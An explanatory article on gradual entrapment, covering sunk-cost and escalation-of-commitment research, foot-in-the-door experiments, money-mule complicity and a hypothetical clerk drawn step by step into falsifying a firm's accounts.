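# Escalation of commitment and gradual entrapment in harmful projects

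## What gradual entrapment is

Gradual entrapment is the process by which small steps lead a person into a course of action they would have refused if someone had proposed all of it at the start. Social psychologists and organisational researchers have studied it most, and moral philosophers have written about what such a person is to blame for. The process matters most when the course of action harms other people, because the person has then helped commit a wrong.

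In a hypothetical case, a manager at a small manufacturing firm asks an accounts clerk in April to backdate a delivery form, as a favour, because it came in two days after the quarter closed. The goods did arrive, and nobody seems to lose anything, so the clerk backdates the form. By June the stock ledger no longer agrees with the forms, and the manager asks the clerk to alter one figure so that they match. In December the manager gives the clerk the annual account to sign, and the clerk signs it. Much more than one figure in the account is false, and a bank will rely on it to lend money.

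The claim is that the clerk would have refused if the manager had asked in April for a signature on a false account. This is the hardest part of the story to establish, because nobody made that request in April. An experimenter can make the large request outright to one group of people, lead another group up to it in steps, and compare how many agree. This estimates the effect across a group but can't settle what this particular clerk would have done.

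In law, "entrapment" is a defence open to a person whom the police or their agents induced to commit a crime. Psychologists also use the word in a narrower sense. In *Face-saving and entrapment*, Brockner, Rubin and Lang (1981) describe conflicts in which people have invested heavily in a goal they have not yet reached, and feel compelled to justify that investment by adding to it, even when success is unlikely. A man who keeps paying to repair a hopeless car fits this description, though he harms nobody. The clerk may not fit it well, because the clerk's only goal in the matter is to get along with the manager.

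### The terms

A sunk cost is money, time or effort already spent that no later choice can recover. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) give the example of two friends who have tickets to a football game on the night of a blizzard. The friend who won his ticket in a contest stays at home, while the one who paid $12 wants to go so that he doesn't waste the money, although it is gone whether or not he goes. Their "sunk cost effect" is the greater tendency to continue with something after investing in it.

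Escalation of commitment means putting more into a chosen course after evidence that it is failing, as when an investor puts more money into a struggling start-up despite financial results that justify abandoning it. Kelly and Milkman, in *Escalation of Commitment*, restrict the term to cases where the objective evidence is against continuing, since adding to a struggling investment is often the right thing to do. Sunk costs are one of several causes of escalation. Staw (1981), in *The Escalation of Commitment To a Course of Action*, points out that people who have suffered a setback can often recover their losses by committing more to the same course, which tempts them to do so and can start a cycle.

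Most research on escalation is about courses of action that are losing money. The clerk's course may be going very well, since the forms match and the bank is satisfied, but the clerk has evidence that it is wrong. Findings about bad investments apply to wrongdoing only if people respond to signs that a course is wrong somewhat as they respond to signs that it is losing money, and that needs separate evidence.

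Foot-in-the-door is the technique of making a small request first so that the other person is more likely to grant a larger one. For example, a charity canvasser might ask a householder to sign a petition one week and to make a donation the next. The donation is the target request, which is what the canvasser wanted from the start.

Complicity means contributing to someone else's wrong while knowing, or being in a position to know, what one is contributing to. A driver who delivers crates he knows are stolen is complicit, even if he dislikes the thieves and earns only his usual wage. Lepora and Goodin stress in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) that people can be involved in others' wrongdoing in many ways, some worse than others.

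Hedges' *g* is a measure of how far apart two groups are, in standard deviations:

*g* = *J* × (*M*₁ − *M*₂) / *s*

Here *M*₁ and *M*₂ are the averages of the two groups, and *s* is their pooled standard deviation, which measures how much people within a group differ. *J* is a correction for small samples, roughly 1 − 3/(4*N* − 9), where *N* is the total number of people. With twenty people in each group, it reduces *g* by about 2%. If clerks who had first backdated a form later altered an average of six numbers and other clerks altered five, with a standard deviation of five, *g* would be about 0.2. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. When scores follow a bell curve, about 58% of the higher group lie above the lower group's average if *g* is 0.2, and about 69% if *g* is 0.5. A small effect is therefore hard to see in any one person, but it may still matter to a recruiter who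 approaches thousands.

### Five ways in which small steps could lead further

There are at least five separate explanations for how small steps could take someone further than one large request, and one can be right where another is wrong.

One explanation has to do with how people see themselves. After backdating the form, the clerk may conclude "I'm someone who is relaxed about paperwork", and the June request then seems in keeping with that. Psychologists call this self-perception, meaning that people infer their attitudes from what they have just done. The inference should be strongest when the clerk had no strong outside reason to comply, since a bribe or a threat would be enough to explain the act. Self-justification has much the same result but starts from discomfort. The clerk comes to think better of backdating to avoid thinking worse of themselves. Brockner (1982) seems to have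 something like this in mind when he treats it as central to entrapment that people keep redefining their involvement as their commitment grows. The clerk, for example, saw the work as a favour in April but sees it as "keeping the books consistent" by October.

Each step also adds to the clerk's investment. The clerk has put in months of work and some goodwill, and stopping would mean admitting that all of it was for nothing. Brockner (1992), in *The Escalation of Commitment to a Failing Course of Action*, reviews evidence that people escalate at least partly because they are unwilling to admit this. The clerk would have to admit to falsifying a document in April, which most people would find much harder than admitting that they had wasted money.

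A stopping point is a step different enough in kind from the last to give a person a reason to refuse, and a finely graded series may have none. Suppose the clerk compares each request only with the one before, and refuses if it is worse by more than some amount *d*. A manager who keeps every increase just under *d* can then reach almost *n* × *d* in *n* steps. If the clerk would refuse to overstate stock by more than two percentage points beyond the last overstatement, ten requests could bring the total close to twenty points, which the clerk would have refused in April. This works only if the clerk never looks at the total, and real people sometimes do. If the clerk does refuse at some step, December is a likely time, because signing an account that outsiders will rely on is a different kind of act from correcting a ledger.

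A series of steps can also hide where it leads. A clerk asked to backdate a delivery form can't tell from the form that a bank will be lending on false accounts by the winter. The clerk's standards need not have shifted. If someone had explained in April where the requests were heading, the clerk would have refused to go on, whereas a clerk who had already come to see falsification as normal would not have.

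The last of the five is the leverage that past acts give other people, through liability, exposure or blackmail. After April, the manager can point out that the clerk has falsified a record too. Criminals who launder money through other people's bank accounts have the same leverage over the people who move the money for them, known as money mules. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) warns in *Money Mules* that a mule who tries to stop may face threats of violence, including against family members. Mules also risk federal charges that carry up to 30 years in prison.

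Hold and investment both make the past a reason to go on, but they differ in what the next choice can change. The $12 is gone whatever the ticket holder decides. The penalty for the April form is still in the future, and the clerk's next choice affects whether it is imposed. A clerk who keeps quiet out of fear of prosecution is therefore not making an error about sunk costs, but may be making a different one, because each further step usually adds to the penalty that the silence is meant to avoid.

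### Selection, in which nobody changes

Each of the five ways depends on the steps changing the clerk's self-image, information, incentives or sense of proportion. If the explanation is selection instead, the early steps only pick out people who were already willing, and those who reach the end would have taken the final step without the earlier ones.

Selection can look very much like entrapment, as a hypothetical example shows. A manager approaches 100 clerks in steps. Eighty backdate a form, 50 of those alter a figure, and 30 of those sign a false account. An investigator who later finds that all 30 signatories have a history of smaller falsifications would naturally conclude that the small ones led to the large one. Now suppose the manager asks another 100 clerks, assigned at random, to sign the false account without the earlier steps. If 30 of them sign, the steps made no difference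 to the total. If only 10 sign, the steps account for 20 of the 30 signatures in the first group.

The comparison has to count everyone who received the first request. Of the clerks who altered the figure, 60% went on to sign, compared with 30% of the unprepared group, but the 60% excludes the 50 people who had already refused. With them included, 30% signed in both groups. Equal rates don't quite prove that nobody changed, because the steps may have drawn some clerks in and made a similar number more wary.

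Selection is still useful to a recruiter. A manager who asks a stranger to sign a false account may be reported, but one who first asks for a backdated form reveals little if the stranger refuses. However, someone who was willing to sign from the start has not, by definition, been gradually entrapped, no matter how many steps there were. Selection and entrapment can also occur together, when early requests filter out the scrupulous and then make those who remain more willing.

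### What the helper knows

The helper who carries out a step may not know its harmful end, may suspect it and not ask, or may know it and continue. IC3 classifies money mules in nearly the same way. Its "unwitting" mules believe they are helping a romantic partner or an employer. Its "witting" mules ignore warning signs or are wilfully blind, and some keep opening accounts after bank staff have warned them. The term "witting" is slightly misleading, because these mules have tried to avoid knowing. Its "complicit" mules know their role and may recruit others.

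One person can pass through all three states. IC3 says that witting mules "generally begin as an unwitting mule". A U.S. Department of Justice booklet is consistent with this, since it says witting mules are motivated by either financial gain or an unwillingness to acknowledge their role. This progression happens often enough for agencies to warn about it, but these are investigators' descriptions without counts, so they don't show how many unwitting mules become witting and how many stop as soon as they understand. Some certainly stop. SecurityWeek reports that a fraudster posing as an Army captain stationed overseas had $10,000 wired to a man he had met online, then told the man to withdraw it in small amounts and send it to a woman in Texas. An FBI section chief told the outlet that mules like this are often horrified when agents explain what they have been doing.

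The clerk goes through the same states over the year. In April the clerk has no idea that there will be a false account. In June a ledger has to be corrected to match a backdated form, which is a fair warning sign, and the clerk could ask what the correction is for. By December the clerk knows the account is false.

For Lepora and Goodin, the least a helper must have for any responsibility is that he "knew (or could and should have known)" both that he might be contributing to another's act and that the act was wrong, a condition that already takes in the clerk of June. Not asking is no way out of complicity on this view, and what IC3 calls "complicit" is only the far end of it. They also offer a formula for blame, which *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of the framework, gives as:

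CB = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)

CB is the helper's blameworthiness, BF is how bad the main wrong is, CF is how much the helper contributed, and SP is how far the helper shares the wrongdoer's purpose. RF is the helper's responsibility, which depends on how voluntary the act was and what the helper knew. A clerk who wants only to keep the job, not to cheat a bank, has an SP of zero but can still be quite blameworthy because of the first term. If RF is zero, so is the blame, so a bank teller who hands over money at gunpoint is complicit in the robbery but not blameworthy.

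The formula gives an awkward result when applied to the clerk's year. The clerk's knowledge grows from April to December, which pushes RF up, but so does the manager's hold, which makes the clerk less free and pushes RF down. The clerk therefore understands the wrong best when refusing would have the worst consequences. Treating the clerk like the teller seems too lenient, because the teller did nothing to arm the robber, while the clerk's own earlier acts supplied the manager's threat, even though the first of them was a favour over a date.

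The National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG) also describes money mules' knowledge as a spectrum, and says law enforcement's response should range across a spectrum too. IC3 warns that even an unwitting mule can face prison, a fine or community service, but SecurityWeek reports that those the FBI judges to be unwitting generally get a stern warning and are not prosecuted. A mule who has received such a warning can hardly claim to be unwitting a second time.

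### Planned escalation and drift

The manager may or may not have planned the sequence. In one version, the manager wanted a signature on a false account from the start, picked the clerk, and began with the delivery form because it was harmless. This is planned escalation, in which the manager recruits the clerk with a target request already in mind. In the other version, the manager was thinking only about a late form in April. The form made the ledger inaccurate, the ledger had to agree with the annual account, and by December the firm needed the loan. Nobody planned this sequence, but the clerk is still asked to sign the same false account.

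Some people plan gradual entrapment. Arkes and Blumer quote a piece published in 1981 in which a nuclear industry executive described his "trick" of getting new plants under construction without the anti-nuclear movement noticing. By the time opponents challenged the licence, there would be "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground", and he did not think anyone in their right mind would stop the work then. He was counting on other people's reluctance to waste a sunk cost, and on hiding the plants from opponents until that cost was large.

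Drift can trap people in most of the same ways as a deliberate plan. The clerk's self-image shifts and the investment grows whether or not anyone intended it. The manager and the clerk also tend to have a hold over each other, since a manager who has drifted into fraud has as much to fear from the clerk as the clerk has from the manager. The biggest difference is that nobody is hiding a goal. A recruiter who is asked "where is this going?" has to lie or give up the plan, but a drifting manager can say in good faith that it isn't going anywhere, so the clerk who asked the right question in April is still reassured.

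The two versions may leave identical records, so an investigator who has only the ledger will struggle to tell them apart. Either version can also turn into the other. A manager who drifted until June may realize by October what the annual account will have to show, and from then on choose the steps deliberately.

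## How past investment keeps people in a failing course

By December the clerk has put months of work into the false records. Most of the evidence on how strongly such an investment makes people continue comes from experiments about money, in which nobody does anything wrong.

Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, asked 240 business students to play a financial executive at a company whose earnings were falling. The company had $10 million to put into one of two product lines, consumer or industrial. Some students chose the line themselves, and others read that someone else had chosen it. They then saw five more years of figures. Some saw that the chosen line had become profitable while the other kept losing money, and the rest saw the reverse. Finally, each student divided $20 million between the two lines.

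Students who had chosen a line that then failed gave it far more of the new money than students who had inherited the same failure. They also gave it more than other students gave to a successful line they had chosen. This is odd, because success would seem to be a better reason than failure to invest again.

These students may not have made a mistake, since the case contained too little information to settle which line deserved the money. A line that is losing money may be the one that needs it. But the right division can't depend on who made the first decision, so it is more informative to compare students who made that decision with students who inherited it. Even that comparison has a selection problem, because a student who picked industrial products presumably believed in them and may have gone on believing in them after five bad years, whereas a student who inherited the choice may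 never have believed in it. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey proposed in 2009 that preferences like these account for the effect of responsibility.

Other researchers have had trouble repeating the result. Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, tested only people whose chosen line had failed, and they saw no escalation. Some participants divided the money about evenly, and others cut the share of the line they had chosen. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, writing in Economics and Business Review (2021), gave Staw's case to 365 Polish speakers, a sample about 50% larger than his. Their participants put more money into whichever line was doing better. The sample gave them an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation, so they should have seen a medium or large effect. However, they left out the short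 written justification that Staw's students gave for the line they chose. They thought that writing it made the design less clear because it improves memory for the case, but having to defend a choice in writing may be part of what commits people to it.

Other recent attempts had more success. In *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, Martens and Orzen (2021) tested the idea with standard methods from experimental economics. Their participants reacted differently to bad news when it meant a financial loss and when they had made the investment themselves. The preregistered *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support for Staw. *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, lists one failed attempt and one with mixed results. In an earlier test with 257 undergraduates, *Psychological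 antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996), responsibility and bad results both increased escalation, but neither was necessary for it. Responsibility for the first step probably adds some pressure to continue, but not enough for a recruiter to count on in any one person.

### Theatre tickets and an unfinished plane

Arkes and Blumer tested the effect of past spending using real purchases instead of an imagined executive role. They had the Ohio University Theater randomly charge its first 60 season-ticket buyers $15, $13 or $8. They excluded six people who had come as couples, then counted colour-coded ticket stubs at each performance.

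| Price paid | Tickets used, first five plays | Tickets used, last five plays |
|---|---|---|
| $15 | 4.11 | 2.28 |
| $13 | 3.32 | 1.84 |
| $8 | 3.29 | 2.18 |

Because prices were assigned at random, the groups should have liked plays about equally. Those who had paid full price still went more often for about six months, after which the differences were no longer significant. This evidence is quite good but weaker than its fame suggests. Each group had fewer than 20 people, and the overall analysis found no significant effect of price, so the result rests on one-tailed comparisons within the first half of the season. People who had paid $13 also went no more often than people who had paid $8, although they should have if a larger sunk cost has a stronger effect. Perhaps getting any discount makes a ticket seem less valuable.

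The effect was much larger in a questionnaire about an aircraft company. Its president has invested $10 million in a plane that radar can't detect, and the project is 90% complete when another firm starts selling a faster and cheaper one. Of 48 students who imagined being the president, 41 (85%) said they would spend the last 10% of the funds. Another 60 students read that the company had not yet spent anything on such a plane, and that the better rival was already on sale when an employee suggested investing $1 million in the project. Only 10 of them (17%) agreed to spend the money.

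Arkes and Blumer worried that students might expect a $1 million plane to be a poor one, so they changed the proposal to $10 million. Again 10 of 60 agreed. The change addresses the worry about quality, but it also means the president in the new story has to pay $10 million for a plane, while the president in the first story gets a finished one for about $1 million more. No version of the question kept both the plane and the remaining cost the same, so some of the gap between 85% and 17% may come from how little is left to pay in the first story. Still, a plane that nobody wants to buy isn't worth $1 million, and most students given the first story would have paid it.

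Arkes and Blumer also asked students to imagine that they had bought two ski trips for the same weekend, one for $100 and one for $50, and expected to enjoy the cheaper one more. Over half (33 of 61) chose the $100 trip. When the trips were instead prizes from a radio station, 44 of 86 still chose the one worth $100. Arkes and Blumer took this to mean that personal involvement is hard to manipulate in a questionnaire. Students may also have taken the higher price as a sign of a better trip, despite being told they expected to enjoy the cheaper one more, in which case the original result had little to do with sunk costs.

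### The dollar auction

A person can also become overcommitted without making an obvious mistake at any one step. In 1971 the economist Martin Shubik described an auction for a dollar bill in which bids go up by five cents. The highest bidder gets the dollar, but the second-highest bidder also has to pay their bid and gets nothing.

Suppose that Ann opens with 5 cents, hoping to make 95. Ben bids 10 cents, and Ann can now either lose her 5 cents or bid 15. She raises, and they continue in turn. These are some of the choices they come to:

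| Who decides | Their last bid | Result of stopping | Next bid | Result if the other then stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | $0.05 | loses $0.05 | $0.15 | gains $0.85 |
| Ben | $0.90 | loses $0.90 | $1.00 | breaks even |
| Ann | $0.95 | loses $0.95 | $1.05 | loses $0.05 |
| Ben | $1.00 | loses $1.00 | $1.10 | loses $0.10 |
| Ann | $2.95 | loses $2.95 | $3.05 | loses $2.05 |

In every row, a bidder who raises ends up 90 cents better off than one who stops, if the other bidder then quits. This is still true after the bids pass a dollar, although from then on the bidders are only trying to lose less. If Ben stops after Ann's bid of $3.05, the auctioneer collects $6.05 for a dollar bill.

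A raise is a gamble, since the other bidder may not give up. Let *x* be Ann's last bid in dollars and *q* the chance that Ben stops if she raises, and suppose that she will stop herself if he doesn't. Raising is better for her when

*q* × (1 − (*x* + 0.10)) + (1 − *q*) × (−(*x* + 0.10)) > −*x*

which simplifies to *q* > 0.10. Her last bid cancels out, as a sunk cost should. Ann may have got this far by ignoring sunk costs perfectly and believing each time that Ben had a better than one in ten chance of giving up. Ben may have believed the same about her. If each of them really does stop with a probability of 10% at every turn, about one auction in eight will go on for at least another 20 raises. So a long and ruinous auction is weak evidence that the bidders were reasoning badly, and the clearest mistake may have been to start.

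In 1986 Barry O'Neill reasoned backwards to work out how two rational bidders would play if both had the same limited amount to spend and knew it. Suppose each has $2.50 and stops when raising would make no difference. Nobody can top a bid of $2.50, and whoever makes it loses $1.50. A bidder who has already bid $1.55 would rather lose $1.50 than $1.55, and so would jump to $2.50 if challenged. A rival who has bid less expects this and won't challenge, so a bid of $1.55 wins, at a loss of 55 cents. Similarly, someone who has bid 60 cents would rather lose 55 cents than 60, and so would jump to $1.55 if challenged. The first bidder should therefore open at 60 cents and the other should stay out, which leaves the winner with a profit of 40 cents.

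It is easy to miss this, and anyone who opens with five cents has missed it. To find the answer, a player has to see the whole game, including what both players can afford, before making the first bid. When a recruiter leads someone into something by small steps, that person usually can't see the whole course before taking the first step, and may not know they are being led.

Psychologists have studied situations in which people lose a little at a time while waiting for a goal. Arkes and Blumer give an example from Brockner, Shaw and Rubin (1979), in which someone who has waited a long time for a bus must decide whether to take a taxi, which would make the wait pointless. Northcraft and Wolf (1984) objected that waiting longer can be sensible, because the bus becomes more likely to come as time passes. Arkes and Blumer accept that such cases are not pure demonstrations of the sunk cost effect.

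### How often the effect appears

Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, combined 98 effect sizes from research published between 1976 and 2013 and found clear evidence of the sunk-cost effect. They separate decisions about using something already paid for, such as a theatre ticket, from decisions about putting more into an unfinished project. When people decide whether to use something they have already paid for, the effect fades with time, as it did in the theatre. It also seems to be stronger in students and younger adults than in older adults, and much of the evidence comes from students.

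Knowing about sunk costs doesn't seem to help much. Roth and colleagues found no sign across the literature that economic training reduces the effect, although some individual studies had found that it does. Arkes and Blumer gave the ski-trip question to economics students who had covered sunk costs in lectures and in their textbook that semester. About a third chose the $100 trip, about the same share as among psychology students who had never taken economics.

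The clerk's case is more like an unfinished project than a theatre ticket, because each falsification adds to the investment. In a 1977 experiment by Staw and Fox, people made several investment decisions in a row. Their commitment didn't steadily decline, and they put significantly more into the third decision than the second. So neither the clerk nor a manager who needs the clerk's help for months can assume that the pull of past investment will wear off.

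The effect is less reliable when people make real choices. Roth and colleagues describe a large field experiment in Zambia in which Ashraf and others sold households a water-purifying solution at different prices. Those who had paid more did not use it more. In a computer game by Friedman and others, players paid to sail to islands and dig for treasure, and most of them ignored what the voyage had cost when deciding whether to keep digging. Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020), cited by Białek and colleagues, found the usual sunk cost effect when they gave people hypothetical stories and the reverse effect when the same people made actual decisions. These results are a reason to be cautious about the 85% in the aircraft story, because what people say they would do as president of an airline may not match what they do with their own money, and is an even weaker guide to what they would do with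 someone else's false accounts.

### Why people keep going

Staw explained escalation as self-justification, since adding to a losing course lets people keep treating their choice as sound. That can't be the whole explanation, because people also want to finish projects when they have no decision of their own to justify. When Arkes and Blumer changed the company in the aircraft story from the reader's own to "Acme Airlines", 37 of 58 people (64%) still wanted to finish the plane, compared with 2 of 37 (5%) who wanted to start one.

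Another explanation comes from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses, in which each further dollar lost hurts less than the one before. Richard Thaler applied this to the two friends with tickets for a game in a blizzard. Suppose that losing *L* dollars causes √*L* units of pain, that sitting in the snow is as bad as losing $4, and that the pleasure of the game exactly makes up for the snow. The friend with the free ticket gets 2 units of pleasure and 2 of pain from going, so he is indifferent. The friend who paid $12 suffers √12, or about 3.5, units of pain if he stays at home. If he goes, the ticket and the snow together cause √(12 + 4), or 4, units of pain, and the 2 units of pleasure reduce this to 2. He goes because the snow adds only about half a unit to the pain of losing $12, which is less than the pleasure he gets from the game.

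This works only if he still counts the $12 as a loss he could recover. If he had written it off, he would be in the same position as his friend. Thaler describes people as keeping a mental account for each purchase. The account stays open until they have had the benefit, and closing it at a loss is painful. That fits the effect fading over the theatre season, if people slowly write off what they paid.

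Arkes and Blumer think the underlying motive is a wish not to seem wasteful. In one of their questions, the owner of a printing company has just spent $200,000 on either delivery trucks or a new printing press when a bankrupt competitor offers a better press for $10,000. 77% of respondents took the offer if the money had gone on trucks, compared with 53% if it had gone on a press, because a second press would make the first look like a waste. Past spending can therefore also discourage a new purchase, which a simple urge to keep spending would not explain. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste* reports an attempt to replicate three later studies by Arkes on the same motive. Two of them replicated, and in one of those, participants rated avoiding waste as their most important reason.

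People may also keep going because they want to finish. Garland found in 1990 that willingness to put more into a project rose steadily with the share of the budget already spent. But a project that has used more of its budget is usually nearer completion, and some researchers think the literature has often confused the effect of past spending with the effect of being close to the end. The difference matters for wrongdoing because people who can't bear to waste what they have put in feel the pull after any large step, even with no end in sight, while people who want to finish feel it most near the end. A recruiter could exploit the desire to finish by describing each new request as the last one.

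Another reason to continue is what other people will think. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) reviewed the proposed causes of escalation and concluded that social ones had received too little attention. *Staying the Course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021) later tested how people judge someone who continues a failing project. Participants read about a chief executive who learned that a competitor had launched a better product when the company's own was 90% developed. They rated an executive who finished the product anyway as having more integrity and being more benevolent than one who cut the losses, by about 0.4 standard deviations on each measure. The difference in perceived ability was smaller and not quite significant.

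Other participants also acted on this judgment when money was involved. They could send money to a person who had made one of the two choices, knowing that the experimenters would triple it and that the recipient could return some. On average, they sent 60% of their money to those who had continued and 47% to those who had stopped. The greater trust was slightly justified, because in a further experiment people who chose to continue returned 35% of the money and the others returned 31%. However, people were no more likely to continue when they knew that someone would see their choice. Dorison and colleagues suggest that people may have internalized others' standards so thoroughly that they follow them even when unobserved. Another possibility is that continuing improves people's reputations but that they continue for other reasons.

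### When continuing makes sense

Past investment often bears on the chance of future success, so escalation is not always irrational. Suppose a $300 prize is in one of ten boxes and opening a box costs $50. The first box has a one in ten chance of containing the prize, so opening it is worth only $30 on its own. After five empty boxes, the next one has a one in five chance and is worth $60. The person has now lost $250, but the case for continuing is better than it was at the start. McAfee and others made the general point in 2007, in a passage that *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* quotes at length, that past investment is irrelevant to the chance of success only when the next dollar is always equally likely to complete the project. Past investment can also be a reason to stop. Someone who has searched most of the house for their keys without finding them should start to suspect that the keys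 are somewhere else.

Continuing can also have option value, the value of keeping a choice open. If $1 million buys a trial with a 20% chance of revealing a product worth $10 million, the trial is worth paying for even though it will probably fail, because the company can stop afterwards. A big loss may even strengthen this argument, because it suggests that results vary a lot, and large variation is good for someone who can profit from successes and stop after failures.

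*Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* also points out that switching to something new has costs, and that people who drop every project when a better one comes along may never finish anything. A course can be bad for a large organisation but good for the people who decide whether to continue it. The British government privately regarded the supersonic airliner Concorde as a commercial disaster, but at each stage particular politicians and officials had an interest in keeping it going. The findings on trust add a personal reason to continue, because a manager may gain more from a reputation for sticking to decisions than the project loses.

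It is therefore hard to prove that people are being irrational in any particular case. The evidence is most convincing where chance decided what people paid, because a random price is no guide to how good the plays will be. But in those experiments the effect is small, as in the theatre, or absent, as in Zambia. The aircraft question gives some direct evidence of bad reasoning. Students who had already invested put the plane's chance of financial success at 41%, and those who had not put it at 34%, although both groups knew about the better rival. The difference is small, but having already spent money gave the first group no reason to be more optimistic.

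### When other people bear the cost

Nobody gets hurt in Staw's business case, and an unwanted plane wastes only money, but some evidence suggests that past investment also affects decisions whose consequences fall on others. Białek and colleagues cite work from 2019 in which doctors continued an unsuccessful treatment that they would not have started for another patient with identical symptoms. The patient suffers most from that decision, although the doctors were presumably trying to help. Dorison and colleagues cite a finding by Olivola (2018) that the sunk cost effect persists when someone else made the investment, so a newcomer could feel bound to continue what a predecessor began.

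The harm itself can become the investment. Arkes and Blumer mention people who argued against ending the Vietnam War before total victory because that would waste the lives already lost. By that reasoning, every death makes the war harder to stop. People who reason this way may care a great deal about the victims, which makes this different from the other ways people come to accept a harm. But they must believe in the goal, so this reasoning is more likely to keep a soldier or an activist involved than a clerk who only wants to keep a job.

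Optimism may carry over more easily. If having invested makes people overrate a project's chance of success, the clerk may overrate the chance that the firm will recover and repay the bank. A clerk who expected repayment could sign the account with little sense of harming anyone, since nobody would lose anything if the firm recovered. The 41% and 34% in the aircraft question are far from showing that this happens.

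Aversion to loss probably carries over less well. In the blizzard example, the person deciding bears both the $12 loss and the cold. The bank's loss isn't in the clerk's mental account, so earlier losses can't make it hurt less, and the clerk may not feel it at all. The public may also not trust someone for persisting in a fraud, since the executive whom participants admired for sticking to a course was wasting a company's money, not defrauding anyone. But others involved in the fraud want to trust someone who keeps going.

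The clerk can also have a reason to continue that the bidders in the dollar auction lack, because the penalty for the earlier falsifications is still avoidable. Let *P* be the penalty for what the clerk has done so far and *a* the extra penalty for one more false figure. Suppose that stopping would bring everything to light, and that with one more figure there is a chance *q* that nobody ever finds out. The clerk does better by continuing when

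(1 − *q*) × (*P* + *a*) < *P*, or *q* > *a* / (*P* + *a*)

After one falsification, when *P* equals *a*, the clerk needs a better than even chance of getting away with it. After ten of the same size, one chance in eleven is enough. The calculation includes only the clerk's penalties, not the bank's loss. Option value also leaves out losses that fall on others, because a clerk who waits another month to see whether sales recover gets that information at the bank's expense.

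## How a small first request prepares a larger one

Past investment doesn't explain the clerk's second step very well. Backdating one form takes a minute, so by June the clerk had almost nothing to lose by stopping. Research on the foot-in-the-door technique covers this early stage, when the first step took very little effort but may still make the next one harder to refuse.

Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published what were probably the first experiments on the technique in 1966, in *Compliance Without Pressure*. In one of them, a caller from a "California Consumers' Group" telephoned women in Palo Alto whose numbers came at random from the directory. Three days later the women got another call, asking them to let five or six men into the house for two hours to count and classify their household products. Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study*, a close reading of the paper,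 gives these results:

| What the caller did the first time | Agreed to the visit |
|---|---|
| Asked for answers to a short survey about soap, and put the questions to those who agreed | 52.8% |
| Asked for answers, then told those who agreed that he was only lining up respondents | 33.3% |
| Described the group and its survey but asked for nothing | 27.8% |
| Made no first call | 22% |

Dolinski (2016) points out in *Techniques of Social Influence* that hearing about the group, or only agreeing to answer questions, did not make women significantly more likely to accept the visit. So familiarity with the caller probably doesn't explain the 52.8%. But the experiment included only 156 women, so the true gap between the first condition and the last could plausibly be anything from about 10 to about 50 percentage points.

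In the other experiment, householders had good reason to refuse the target request. It was to have a large, badly lettered road-safety sign in the front yard for seven to ten days, where it would hide most of the house. Two weeks earlier, other researchers had asked some of the householders for something much smaller:

| First request | People | Agreed to the large sign |
|---|---|---|
| Put up a three-inch road-safety sign | 25 | 76.0% |
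| Sign a petition for road safety | 23 | 47.8% |
| Put up a three-inch "Keep California Beautiful" sign | 21 | 47.6% |
| Sign a petition to keep California beautiful | 19 | 47.4% |
| None | 24 | 16.7% |

The people who came about the large sign had not made the small request and didn't know which householders had received one, so nobody can have agreed out of loyalty to the first visitor. The 76% figure is more doubtful than the rest because it represents only 19 of 25 people. Freedman and Fraser also assigned conditions by block instead of by household, and neighbours tend to resemble each other. A later experiment, *Compliance in the foot-in-the-door technique as a function of issue similarity*, found that it made no difference whether the two requests concerned the same issue.

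### Counting the people who refuse

Selection can make a small first request look effective, as it did with the manager's 100 clerks. Suppose a recruiter makes a large request to 1,000 people, and 200 agree. The recruiter then approaches another 1,000 people with a small request first. Of these, 600 grant the small request, and 198 of the 600, or 33%, go on to grant the large one. The recruiter has two fewer agreements than before, yet the rate of agreement seems to have risen from 20% to 33% because the second figure counts only people who granted the small request.

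Experimenters therefore divide by everyone they assigned to a condition. Let *f* be the share who grant the small request, *s* the share of those who then grant the large one, and *r* the share of refusers who grant the large one anyway. The rate to compare with the cold rate is

*f* × *s* + (1 − *f*) × *r*

In the example, this is 0.6 × 0.33 + 0.4 × 0, or 19.8%, about the same as the 20% who agree without a smaller request first.

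Freedman and Fraser's 52.8% is a share of all the women, including the roughly one-third who refused to answer questions about soap, none of whom later accepted the visit. About 79% of the women who answered the questions must therefore have agreed to the visit (52.8% divided by two-thirds). Selection alone would have produced about 33% (22% divided by two-thirds), if every woman who was willing to let the men in was also willing to talk about soap. Selection can't account for a gap that size, although chance may have enlarged it.

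The sign experiment's percentages also cover everyone who received a first request, but Freedman and Fraser didn't report how many people agreed to it. Some later accounts say that nearly everyone did, but Macmillan Learning could not find this in the paper. Some of those who accepted the large sign may therefore have refused the small first request, though Dolinski says that people who refuse a first request nearly always refuse the next one too.

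### Later experiments

Many later experiments found the effect, most of them in aid of good causes. Patricia Pliner and colleagues asked residents of a small town to wear stickers about caring for cancer patients, and nobody refused. The next day those residents gave more generously to a cancer collection than others did. Jacob Hornik and Tamar Zaig found that people were considerably more willing to answer telephone questions about subjects such as income and pornographic films after some less invasive personal questions. Such answers are closer to what a recruiter might want, because they can give the recruiter a hold over the person.

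A small first request can prepare a larger one even when the person can't see or hear who is asking. *Fund-Raising on the Web* (2001) reports that, among 1,008 people, those whom a web page first asked to sign a petition were more likely to comply with a donation request. Staged requests by chatbots are a later, similar case.

But the effect is usually much smaller than it was in 1966. According to *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*, by Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski (2020), meta-analyses tend to report small effects, and nobody has since found one as large as Freedman and Fraser's. Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski repeated the household-products experiment in Poland and Ukraine in 2003 and 2013. In 2003 the small request raised agreement in Ukraine but not in Poland. In 2013 it had no significant effect in either country.

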